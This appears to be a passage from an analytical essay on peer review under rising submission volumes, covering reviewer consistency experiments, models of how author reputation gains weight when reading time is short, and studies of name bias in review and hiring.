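AISI shortlisted about one application in eight, a rate between those in the top two rows of the table. If its assessors were as consistent as NeurIPS committees, a second set of assessors would have replaced between 63 and 89 per cent of the shortlist. The comparison is loose because off-topic applications are easy to agree on, while plans for future work are probably harder to judge than finished papers. Baig and colleagues' measurements of agreement among safety researchers are more directly relevant.

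### Review scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, whose decisions would be perfectly consistent but worthless. Likewise, two committees that favoured famous authors would agree more often than two that ignored names. A fund that shows its assessors the applicants' names should therefore not take high agreement as proof that the assessors are judging the work well.

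As an imperfect check on reviewers' accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05, within the margin of error of zero). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

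The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Citations also depend on an author's fame, so they are a poor measure of merit when the concern is reputation's influence. Still, the finding fits the example of the 40 papers, in which reviewers can rule out weak work but cannot rank the rest.

Authors seem to know something about their papers that reviewers miss. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su describe a study in which 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions to the 2023 conference. The papers that authors ranked first later received twice as many citations, on average, as those they ranked last, and the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Authors may have promoted their favourites harder, which would explain some of the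 difference. But if authors do know which of their papers are best, a conference benefits when they hold back the rest, and they have less reason to do so when AI makes papers easier to write.

### Has growth made decisions less consistent?

Between the two experiments, submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold, but consistency hardly changed. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence for many researchers' assumption that review was getting noisier as the conference grew. This counts against the simple view that more submissions mean worse decisions.

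The comparison between 2014 and 2021 is weaker evidence about overload, because the number of reviewers grew as fast as the number of submissions. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers in 2014 and more than 8,000 in 2021, or about 1.1 submissions per reviewer both times. The experiments show that a conference can recruit thousands of new reviewers without its decisions becoming visibly more random, but not what happens when recruitment falls behind. The 2014 sample was also small enough that the true disagreement rate could have been anywhere from 19 to 33 per cent, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT was released.

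No conference appears to have published a rerun of the two NeurIPS experiments in 2025 or 2026, and in October 2026 Huang still described them as the only direct measurements. The NeurIPS chairs wrote in 2025 that growth makes review noisier, citing first-time area chairs and new topics with few experts, but they did not report using a second committee to test this. The randomised experiments at NeurIPS and ICML in 2026 concern reviewers' use of AI.

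The extra reviewing work does little to justify the gap. The 2021 experiment added about 10 per cent to the reviewing load because it duplicated a tenth of all papers, but precision depends on the number of papers duplicated, so a larger conference can duplicate a smaller share. At ICLR 2027, duplicating 900 papers with three reviews each would have added about 2,700 reviews to some 125,000, or roughly 2 per cent.

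Without a rerun, the only recent evidence comes from models fitted to ICLR's public scores. Huang used final scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each paper, and estimated that they would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of decisions, with no reliable trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement. For papers that reached a decision at NeurIPS 2021, it estimated 21.9 per cent disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the true figure was 26.6 per cent.

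Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reach a gloomier conclusion from the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. They treat each score as the paper's quality plus a random error. If the error's variance is *v* times the variance of quality, two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + *v*). They estimate that *v* rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, which lowers the correlation from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, a second committee would have accepted 56 per cent of the papers the first accepted in 2023, but only 47 per cent in 2027. The chance of rejecting a paper from the top tenth rose from 13 to 25 per cent.

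Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the earlier part of this decline. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less than before. But the estimated spread in quality between papers shrank by a third, as fewer papers received clearly high scores and more scored near the acceptance threshold. Either outstanding papers made up a smaller share of submissions, or reviewers had become more reluctant to give top marks. Either way, reviewers would find it harder to rank papers even with plenty of time.

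The sharpest drop came in 2027, when the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32 per cent fell by 5.4 points. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute 4.7 of those points to how the organisers ran the review, with a coarser scoring scale and missing reviews. By early November, 40,458 papers had public scores, about twice as many as the year before. That is well short of the unofficial count of 60,000 submissions, and suggests that the conference doubled in size rather than tripled. Papers had 3.1 reviews each on average, down from 3.8 or more in earlier years, and reviewers scored them on four levels instead of six. This left so few possible averages that about a fifth of papers in the simulation tied exactly at the acceptance line.

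Their findings do not contradict Huang's, since they also find no trend in final scores up to 2025. But "quality" in their model means only what reviewers agree on, the 2027 scores are an early snapshot, and they are arguing for a review system they designed. The fall in reviews per paper, however, is a direct sign of overload and does not depend on their model.

### Why a lottery favours those who submit most

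Noise in reviewing does not by itself favour famous authors. If reviewers cannot see names, chance helps an unknown author's paper as often as it helps an equally good paper by a famous author. If established authors write better papers on average, noise narrows their lead, because it lets in more weak papers and keeps out more strong ones. But noise does favour authors who submit more papers, because each submission is another chance of acceptance.

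Suppose a conference accepts 25 per cent of papers and decides on each independently. A group that submits *n* papers then has a 1 − 0.75ⁿ chance of at least one acceptance, which is 25 per cent for one paper, 76 per cent for five and 94 per cent for ten.

If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance and a strong one has a 50 per cent chance, a group that submits ten weak papers has a 65 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, which is higher than if it submits one strong paper. If reviewers made no mistakes, all ten weak papers would be rejected. In the 2021 experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, a group sending ten typical rejected papers to a new committee would have about an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

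Decisions on one group's papers are not fully independent, because the papers share the group's strengths and weaknesses. In the extreme case where reviewers accepted all ten or rejected all ten, the chance of at least one acceptance would stay at 25 per cent. The expected number of acceptances would still be 2.5, ten times the number for a single paper.

Whether easily produced AI output helps well-resourced groups therefore depends on whether they increase their submissions more than everyone else. If 100 equally able groups each submit one paper for 25 places, each has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. If one group submits ten papers while the others still submit one, its chance of at least one acceptance rises to about 93 per cent, and each other group's falls to about 23 per cent. If all 100 groups submit ten, each group's chance of at least one acceptance is about 22 per cent, slightly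 below the original 25, and reviewers have ten times as much to read.

A large laboratory has more agents and more staff to turn their results into papers, so it could gain from volume even if reviewers never learned who wrote them. Early evidence does not yet show this. The AI writing tools that Kusumegi and colleagues studied raised outsiders' output most, though those tools needed no computing budget. Mass submission by individuals was also rare at ICLR in 2026, before the conference capped it. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had their names on more than 20 papers, and many of them had acceptance rates well below average. But a low acceptance rate per paper is what one would expect from people who submit everything they have.

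Noisy reviewing also encourages people to submit more. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models authors who submit to a leading journal whenever their chance of acceptance exceeds the burden of submitting divided by the value of acceptance. If acceptance is worth five times the burden, any chance above 20 per cent is enough. In the model, less accurate reviewing gives more weak papers a good enough chance to be worth submitting. The extra submissions force editors to use less suitable reviewers or overwork the good ones, which makes reviewing even less accurate. The model gives each author only one manuscript, so it omits the further growth in submissions when AI makes additional manuscripts easier to produce.

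Some evidence supports the first step of this cycle. In *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, Adda and Ottaviani (2024) studied a change in how the European Research Council divided its budget between fields, and found that when the noise in a field's evaluations rose by one standard deviation, applications rose by 0.4 of a standard deviation. Overconfidence probably adds to the effect. In Rastogi and colleagues' survey, the typical NeurIPS 2021 author put a paper's chance of acceptance at 70 per cent, when the actual rate was about 26 per cent.

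These partly random decisions then become part of an author's reputation. Employers and funders count papers at leading conferences, and Cortes and Lawrence warn that such counts are especially unreliable for people early in their careers, who have submitted few papers. A researcher whose one good paper was rejected through bad luck has no acceptances, while a group that submitted ten mediocre papers probably has at least one. An evaluator who sees only acceptances cannot tell which did the better work.

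## Calculating how much a name counts when reading time is short

An evaluator who sees the author's name and has only a few minutes for the paper must decide how to weigh the name against a quick reading. Statisticians have a standard formula for combining a general expectation, here based on the name, with a noisy observation, here the reading. The formula gives the name more weight as reading time shrinks, even if the evaluator has no prejudice and only wants the best estimate of the paper's quality.

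### The weighting formula

Suppose the papers from a group of authors vary in quality around the group's average, with variance *T*. The group might be a laboratory's staff, all first-time applicants, or one person's earlier papers. Reading a paper gives the evaluator a score, which equals the paper's quality plus a random error. Longer reading shrinks the error, so that after *n* hours its variance is *S*/*n*. If quality and error both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate is

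estimate = *w* × reading + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *T* / (*T* + *S*/*n*).

The reputation weight is 1 − *w*. With *T* = 1 and *S* = 4, an evaluator who reads for four hours has an error variance of 1 and gives the reading and the group average equal weights of 0.5. An evaluator who reads for one hour has an error variance of 4, so *w* falls to 0.2 and the reputation weight rises to 0.8.

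A high reputation weight helps known authors only if their papers are better on average. Suppose their average is 1 and the average for unknown authors is 0. To tie with a known author's paper, an unknown author's paper must read better by (1 − *w*)/*w*, which equals *S*/(*nT*). That is 1 unit after four hours of reading and 4 units after one hour. If an unknown author's paper reads as a 3 and a known author's as a 1, an evaluator who has read for four hours estimates them at 1.5 and 1.0 and picks the unknown author's paper. If the papers read the same way after only one hour, the evaluator estimates them at 0.6 and 1.0 and picks the known author's paper.

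The effect on a shortlist is larger than these weights suggest. The table is for a hypothetical fund that receives equal numbers of applications from the two groups and shortlists the best eighth, roughly AISI's rate.

| Reading time | Reputation weight | Lead an unknown author's paper needs | Unknown authors' share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| 4 hours | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5% |
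| 2 hours | 0.67 | 2 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 4 | 0.7% |

Even a perfect reader would give unknown authors only 15 per cent of the places, because the assumed gap between the groups is large. A hurried reader would give them about a twentieth of that share, with the same applications and no dislike of newcomers.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect of time, because its error term shrinks towards zero as reading time increases. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that much of the error is personal opinion, which more reading would not remove. If opinion adds a fixed variance of 1, cutting the reading from four hours to one raises the reputation weight from 0.67 to 0.83, a smaller rise from a higher starting point than in the original formula. If evaluators can't see names, they fall back on the average of all submissions, which favours nobody.

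### Unequal results from equally good groups

Known authors can have an advantage even when they are no better than unknown ones. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, Heesen and Romeijn (2019) consider a journal editor who chooses between papers from an established research programme and a new one. Both programmes produce equally good work, the reviewers are unbiased, and the editor wants only to publish the best papers. But the editor knows more of the authors in the established programme, including which of them usually write good papers.

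Heesen (2018), in *When Journal Editors Play Favorites*, had already worked out the case where everything is normally distributed. If the journal accepts fewer than half its submissions, the editor accepts more papers from known authors than from strangers, and the known authors' accepted papers are also better on average.

Suppose the average quality of authors' papers has variance 1 across authors, each author's papers vary around that average with variance 1, and the editor accepts a paper if its estimated quality is at least 1.5 above the field's average. About 14 per cent of papers in each programme are truly that good. With four hours per paper and *S* = 4 as before, the editor accepts 11.0 per cent of papers by known authors and 9.7 per cent of those by strangers. With one hour per paper, the figures are 8.5 and 3.3 per cent. The estimate for a stranger's paper starts at the field's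 average, well below the threshold, and a short reading seldom raises it enough. For a known good author, the estimate starts near or above the threshold. Being known hurts weak authors, but the editor would have rejected most of their papers anyway.

Heesen and Romeijn prove that, even without assuming normal distributions, if knowing the author sometimes changes the decision, the established programme must have a higher acceptance rate, better accepted papers on average, or both. An editor who equalises the acceptance rates will therefore publish better papers on average from the established programme, and readers will wrongly conclude that the programme does better work. Heesen and Romeijn call this a statistical Matthew effect. The effect would favour newcomers if the editor knew them better, but that is unlikely in a small field where funders and senior researchers have often worked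 together.

Hiding names from the editor as well as the reviewers removes this effect, but the editor then loses information that would have helped in choosing good papers. Heesen concludes that when editors use what they know about authors, a journal's overall quality could rise or fall, because one of the two biases he studies improves selection and the other harms it.

Anonymity also does not equalise the error rates if the new programme's papers are weaker on average, for instance because it has less money and less developed methods. This table shows the case where reviewers who see no names treat papers of equal quality equally.

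| Quality | Chance of acceptance | Established programme, per 100 papers | New programme, per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 90% | 30 | 5 |
| Good | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Slightly below standard | 30% | 25 | 35 |
| Poor | 5% | 15 | 40 |

The reviewers reject 25 per cent of the established programme's excellent and good papers but 34 per cent of the new programme's, because more of the new programme's good papers are only just good enough. Among accepted papers, 15 per cent of the established programme's are below standard, against 43 per cent of the new programme's, so readers who see only what the journal publishes will think less of the new programme. Heesen and Romeijn prove that both error rates are at least as high for the weaker programme across a wide family of quality distributions, and suggest giving borderline papers extra review.

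### Rejecting unread papers or screening them

These calculations assume that somebody reads every paper. If nobody reads a paper, *n* is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the name. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) models a journal whose expert reviewers read a random 25 per cent of submissions and judge them without error. The journal can reject the other 75 per cent unread or put them through a fast screen, such as an AI tool, that passes 75 per cent of good papers and 20 per cent of bad ones. Readers see only whether the journal approved a paper, not whether an expert or the screen approved it.

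Fourie measures the value of approval as the chance that an approved paper is good minus the chance that an unapproved paper is good. Unapproved papers matter because readers compare the two groups. When a journal rejects papers without reading them, many good papers go unapproved, so a lack of approval looks less bad.

| Share of good papers | Journal's rule | Approved papers that are good | Unapproved papers that are good | Value of approval |
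|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject unread papers | 100% | 15.8% | 0.842 |
| 20% | Screen unread papers | 57.5% | 5.2% | 0.523 |
| 60% | Reject unread papers | 100% | 52.9% | 0.471 |
| 60% | Screen unread papers | 89.0% | 24.9% | 0.642 |

Approval is worth the same under both rules when 41.0 per cent of papers are good. Below that share, it is worth more when the journal rejects unread papers, and above it, when the journal screens them. This value is what an author gains by being approved, and Fourie warns against treating it as a measure of a journal's benefit to science. A fund that wants to find good projects would also count the good ones it missed. When 60 of 100 papers are good, the journal that rejects unread papers approves 15 good ones, while the journal that screens approves about 49 good ones and 6 bad ones.

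To study reputation, Fourie then lets readers see which of two groups an author belongs to. One group produces a larger share of good work. Reviewers don't know which group an author belongs to, and the screen doesn't use that information. The price of pedigree is the difference between readers' estimates for the two groups' papers, which the next table gives in percentage points. The figures for unapproved papers are Fourie's own, and those for approved papers follow from the same assumptions.

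| Share of good work in the two groups | Journal's rule | Gap among unapproved papers | Gap among approved papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | Reject unread papers | 8.5 | 0 |
| 20% and 30% | Screen unread papers | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| 80% and 90% | Reject unread papers | 12.1 | 0 |
| 80% and 90% | Screen unread papers | 19.6 | 2.4 |

When good work is scarce in both groups, rejecting papers unread makes names count for more among the rejected papers. Most of those papers were never read, so readers learn little from the lack of approval and rely on the author's group. A paper that fails a screen is probably bad whoever wrote it. But the screen also lets some bad papers through, so readers start to consider names among approved papers, where names had been irrelevant when approval came only from experts. When good work is common in both groups, screening instead makes names count for more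 among unapproved papers. The switch comes when a midpoint between the two groups' shares of good work passes 71.1 per cent.

Neither rule changes how well a group's papers do on average across approved and unapproved papers together, only where the name matters. This matters in practice for alignment because researchers read many preprints and forum posts that no journal or conference has approved. If most submissions are weak and a conference rejects the overflow unread, the rejected authors depend more on their names when they post the work elsewhere.

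### What changes when authors have the same tool

A journal's screen is unlikely to stay secret. If it runs on a commercial AI model, authors can run the same model on their drafts and fix whatever it flags. Fourie works out the consequences, assuming that such fixes change what the screen detects but not whether the paper is good.

If fixing a paper is expensive, nobody does it and the screen works as before. At an intermediate cost, only some authors with flagged papers fix them, so approval must be worth just enough to leave these authors indifferent. That value is the cost of fixing divided by the chance that the paper goes to the screen, plus any fee for approval. If approval were worth more, all of them would fix their papers, and if it were worth less, none would. Suppose there is no fee, the chance of going to the screen is 0.75, and fixing costs 0.3 on a scale where a paper known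 to be good is worth 1. Approval is then worth 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, however accurate the screen was in trials.

If fixing a paper takes little enough effort, everyone does it and the screen passes every paper it reads. When 20 per cent of papers are good, the value of approval then falls from 0.523 to 0.250. Only 25 per cent of approved papers are good, barely more than among all submissions, so readers have little except the names to help them choose between approved papers. Expert review keeps its value because the experts judge the part of quality that the fixes do not change. When everyone fixes their papers, rejecting unread papers makes approval more valuable if fewer than half of the papers are good.

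Fourie chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real journal. The model also treats every rejection as final, although many authors submit elsewhere, and assumes that experts never make mistakes, although the consistency experiments show that they do. Fourie doesn't claim to know whether AI raises or lowers the share of good work. AI makes weak papers easier to produce, but it also lets people finish good projects that they lacked the skill or time to carry out. The result most likely to hold under more realistic assumptions is that a screen's accuracy in a trial is a poor guide to its accuracy once authors can test drafts against it.

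### What happened when AI wrote job applications

Freelance hiring offers a test of part of this reasoning because AI has already changed the number of applications and what employers can learn from them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Employers also see the applicant's ratings and work history, which the platform uses to rank applications. According to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes.

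Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal addressed the job, then estimated how much that score and the applicant's reputation affected hiring. They expressed each effect as the price cut that would have improved an applicant's chances by the same amount.

| | Before ChatGPT | After AI writing tools spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average applications the employer considered | 12 | 17 |
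| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better tailored | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored proposal helped an applicant nearly as much as a good reputation. Afterwards, reputation helped about three times as much as tailoring. Employers had good reason to discount the writing, because tailoring used to show that the applicant had spent time on the job description, and it predicted a five-star result. Among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time, and across all applications tailoring no longer predicted success. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose in papers lost its value as a signal in the same way. In the formula, this loss raises *S*, because an hour with the text reveals less, and a higher *S* increases the reputation weight just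 as a shorter reading does.

Applications more than doubled over the same period, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether the overload or the loss of the signal was responsible. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to separating the two, using 5.8 million applications on the same platform from the months before and after it launched its AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, weakened by 52 per cent, starting in the first month, while the link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22 per cent. The platform limits how many applications each person can send, and Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in volume after the launch, so reputation seems to have gained weight because the letters became less informative. Other changes that spring could have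 contributed, including the release of GPT-4 a month earlier.

The shift appeared only at the first stage, and the link between reputation and job offers did not change detectably. Employers apparently used reputation to decide whom to talk to, then judged them in other ways. A fund that shortlists quickly and then reads closely might see the same pattern, but nearly all of AISI's rejections came at the quick stage.

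The evidence is mixed on whether a greater weight on reputation protects established workers from newcomers. People who had never been hired on the platform sent 12.5 per cent of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7 per cent afterwards, and their share of the applications that employers considered rose from 8.0 to 15.0 per cent. The figures for considered applications are approximate, because Galdin and Silbert inferred them from clicks and rankings, but they do not suggest that employers stopped looking at newcomers.

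Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The changes between groups with different reputations, countries and arrival times were "far more muted". These visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ability that employers could previously infer from proposals. The main losers were therefore able people whose records looked like everyone else's. If alignment followed this pattern and reputation counted for more, the field would lose good work without established authors gaining much advantage.

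These employers can judge a freelancer by many small jobs, each rated by a client soon after it was finished, but alignment evaluators may have only a handful of a researcher's papers, whose value is still in dispute. They might sensibly give such a thin record less weight, or they might use cruder markers such as the name of a laboratory.

### Why a name might come to predict less

The same formula also suggests why known authors' advantage may not grow. A name helps an author only because the known group's average is higher. If anyone can run an AI researcher as cheaply as Anthropic's team did, two people who give it the same problem will get work of similar quality, whether they have published 20 papers or none. As the gap between the two groups' averages shrinks, an unknown author needs a smaller lead. With one hour of reading, a gap of 1 requires a lead of 4 units, but a gap of 0.25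 requires only 1 unit, the same as after four hours of reading today. If the gap disappears, evaluators who read for one hour still put 80 per cent of the weight on the group average, but that average is the same for everyone, so a name gives no advantage.

Known authors' papers may also become less uniform if AI lets them publish more than they can vet, which would raise *T* in the formula. If *T* rises from 1 to 4, the reputation weight after one hour of reading falls from 0.8 back to 0.5, which cancels the effect of losing three hours of reading time. On this argument, the increase in AI work could leave names with less influence than they have now, even though evaluators are busier.

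Evidence from writing supports the first step. Cui and colleagues found that the AI tool helped the weakest letter-writers most. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better tailored gained about half as much as the average worker. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise reports field experiments in which language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

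But these results also expose a difficulty with the argument, because AI can make two applications look alike without making the applicants equally good. In the formula, making applications look alike raises *S* and strengthens the case for relying on names, while making applicants closer in quality reduces the gap and weakens that case. The Freelancer.com results show that applications came to look more alike. The argument depends on AI reducing the gap in research itself, which none of these studies measured.

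People with access to the same AI researcher may also differ greatly in what they do with it. Someone still has to choose a problem worth solving, notice when an experiment does not test the claim, and pay for the computing. Even on Freelancer.com, workers who had written better letters before the tool arrived spent longer editing its drafts, and those who edited longer tended to get more job offers. If good judgement becomes more valuable, as Africa expects, the authors who have it might be the ones evaluators already know.

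Evaluators also have to notice that the gap has shrunk. If it falls to 0.25 but they still believe it is 1, a reader with one hour will demand a lead of 4 units when only 1 is justified. Employers discounted AI-written letters within weeks because anyone could see that letters had become easy to write, but evaluators have to read some of unknown authors' research closely to learn that it has improved.

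### The assumptions that decide the outcome

Whether names gain or lose influence depends on the quantities in the formula, what evaluators believe about those quantities, and whether evaluators see names at all.

| Assumption | Names gain influence if | Names lose influence if |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per paper | Submissions grow faster than competent readers | Readers keep up with submissions |
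| What an hour of reading reveals | Polished text hides weak research | A benchmark or proof checker settles the main claim |
| Gap between known and unknown authors | Computing, good judgement or access to the best models stays with a few groups | Newcomers get equally good work from AI |
| Variation within each group | Known authors still check everything they publish | Known authors publish more than they can check |
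| Evaluators' beliefs | Evaluators rely on records from before AI | Evaluators check how recent work turned out |

The first two rows suggest that names will count for more in conceptual alignment work, because AI can produce such work quickly and no benchmark can measure its quality. The third row is the most uncertain, and it could outweigh the others, because even a tenfold cut in reading time doesn't help known authors if evaluators realise that their papers are no better than anyone else's.

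A venue could measure most of these quantities itself. Fourie proposes putting the same manuscripts through both a fast screen and an independent expert review. If the experts read a random sample of submissions with the names removed, their scores would show how much the groups' averages differ and how much papers vary within each group. Comparing those scores with quick readings of the same papers would show how much accuracy the venue loses by hurrying. Acceptance records are not enough for this, because no expert has judged the papers that a venue rejected for lack of readers.

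## Testing whether reviewers favour known authors

Known authors may get better reviews because reviewers favour their names, or because they write better papers. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by hiding names, by putting different names on the same paper, and by comparing papers whose authors reviewers could and could not look up. They found that names had anywhere from a very large effect to almost none. The results differ partly because people in some tests were deciding what to read, while people in others already had a paper to judge.

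### Hiding names in busy weeks

In the early 2000s, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body of engineers that writes technical standards for the Internet, had more proposals than its members could read. It received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each. An email announced each one with its title, authors and abstract. From 1999, clerks who fell behind in the rush before IETF meetings often replaced some of the authors' names in these emails with "et al." Anyone who opened the document could still see the full list on its front page.

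Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) realised in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* that the clerks had accidentally run an experiment. They studied 3,719 proposals that people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003, of which the IETF published 6.9 per cent. They counted as high-status any author who had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job much like editing a journal. Proposals from busy weeks might do worse for other reasons, such as hasty writing. To allow for this, they took the fall in publication rates when the clerks hid a chair's name and subtracted the fall when the clerks hid ordinary authors' names. The rates below follow from their simplest model.

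| | Names shown | Names hidden | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |
| A chair among the authors | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 points |
| Chairs' advantage | 10.1 points | 3.5 points | 6.6 points |

The name therefore accounts for 6.6 of the 10.1 points, or about two thirds of the chairs' advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, raises this share to as much as three quarters.

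The subtraction assumes that a busy week lowered both groups' chance of publication by the same number of percentage points. Proportionally, ordinary authors' chance fell further, by 93 per cent compared with 75 per cent for chairs. The result looks more robust once the model accounts for the meeting calendar and the proposals' other features. Ordinary authors then lose only about 2.5 points, and chairs lose 5.8 points more than that. But the clerks hid a chair's name on just 127 proposals, and by the simple model's estimate the IETF published about five of those.

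Authors' names seem to have helped proposals mainly by getting people to read them. Members discussed the average proposal on 1.4 mailing lists. A chair's proposal came up on 0.68 more lists than other people's, and hiding the chair's name reduced that gap by 0.48. Chairs also revised their proposals more often than other people did, but the difference was much smaller when the announcement left out their names. Simcoe and Waguespack suggest that early comments help authors improve a proposal and encourage them to persist with it.

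Simcoe and Waguespack also checked whether the chairs' work deserved the attention. If members had accepted chairs' proposals with little scrutiny, the published ones should have been worse than other people's. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more often, and patents, which come largely from outside the IETF, cited it about equally. Academic articles cited it less in one version of the analysis. They tentatively conclude that the names pointed readers to better work, so even an unprejudiced reader who was short of time would have used them. Average citations are a crude test, because a few outstanding documents by chairs could raise the average even if many others were weak and barely accepted.

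The results for another 1,326 documents, which working groups had in effect commissioned, bear most directly on overload. These documents got more scrutiny, and the IETF published 46.8 per cent of them. Hiding a chair's name made practically no difference here, as one would expect if people rely on names when they lack time to read. But the evidence is thin, because the clerks hid a chair's name on only about 54 of these documents, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of 15 points. Members may also have trusted the working group's endorsement instead of the author's name.

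The study also did not compare the influence of authors' names in busy and quiet weeks, because the clerks hid names mostly in busy ones. A forum or archive that announces new work by email could make that comparison by leaving names off a random half of its announcements all year. If overload increases the influence of names, removing them should narrow the gap between known and unknown authors most in the busiest weeks.

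### Showing one paper under different names

The cleanest way to hold quality constant is to send every reviewer the same paper. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them had written. The two were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, as corresponding author, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

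The team took several precautions that anyone repeating the test would need. They kept the paper off the Internet until they had finished, so reviewers could not search for the title. They assigned whole institutions, rather than individuals, to a condition to stop colleagues from comparing notes. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not influence who agreed to review.

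| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

At this journal, 93 per cent of papers that survive the first round are eventually published, so the first column is close to the final decision. Smith's name also raised the scores for whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions, although the text was identical.

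These reviewers had agreed to write a full report, and they spent about as long on it whichever name they saw. So a name can sway reviewers who are not skimming, and giving them more time would not remove the whole effect. It is unclear how large the effect usually is, because few papers carry a laureate's name and the team tested only one paper. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on that paper, and a name would matter less on one that was plainly excellent or flawed.

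In two further conditions, the invitation itself named an author. Of the people who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody, and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were more lenient than those who found it only on the manuscript. This offset part of the penalty, and Inoua's results in that condition were no longer clearly worse than with no name at all. Smith kept his advantage whether or not the invitation named him.

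This design would be hard to copy in alignment research. For each condition in which the invitation named an author, the team had to invite between 500 and 800 people to get about 100 reports. A field with a few hundred qualified reviewers could run at most one such test before reviewers heard about it.

### Splitting a conference's reviewers into two pools

A conference can instead run the test on its own submissions. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports such a test at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers split reviewers into a single-blind pool and a double-blind pool. Reviewers in both pools were anonymous to authors, but only the single-blind reviewers could see who the authors were. Each of about 500 papers went to two reviewers from each pool.

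The single-blind reviewers were significantly more likely than the double-blind reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. Names had already affected the bidding, in which reviewers told the organisers which papers they wanted to review. The single-blind reviewers bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions. The finance reviewers' replies and the IETF's mailing lists also show known names attracting readers before anyone has judged the work.

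The following year the conference switched to double-blind review. But in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) found a flaw in Tomkins and colleagues' statistics. Because famous authors might write better papers, Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for each paper's quality, which they estimated by averaging its two double-blind scores. Those scores were noisy. The correlation between a paper's two reviewers was only 0.37, which gives the average a reliability of 2 × 0.37/(1 + 0.37), or 0.54. In a simple linear model, the adjustment would then remove only 54 per cent of a real difference in quality, and the other 46 per cent would look like favouritism.

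Stelmakh and colleagues show that under plausible conditions the test can report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, when it should do so at most 5 per cent of the time. A larger sample makes this worse, because it makes the estimate of the spurious difference more precise. The bidding adds another problem, since reviewers who chose papers partly by authors' names may have ended up with a different mix of papers from reviewers who could not see the names. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that this test could not establish that the conference's reviewers were biased, not that the reviewers were unbiased.

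An organiser can avoid this flaw by comparing each paper with itself. For each paper, the organiser can subtract the share of double-blind reviewers who recommended it from the share of single-blind reviewers who did, then compare the average difference for famous authors' papers with the average for everyone else's. Both groups of reviewers judge the same paper, so its quality cancels out and nobody has to estimate it. To keep names from affecting the bidding, the organiser can hide them until every paper has its reviewers, then choose at random which reviewers will see the names.

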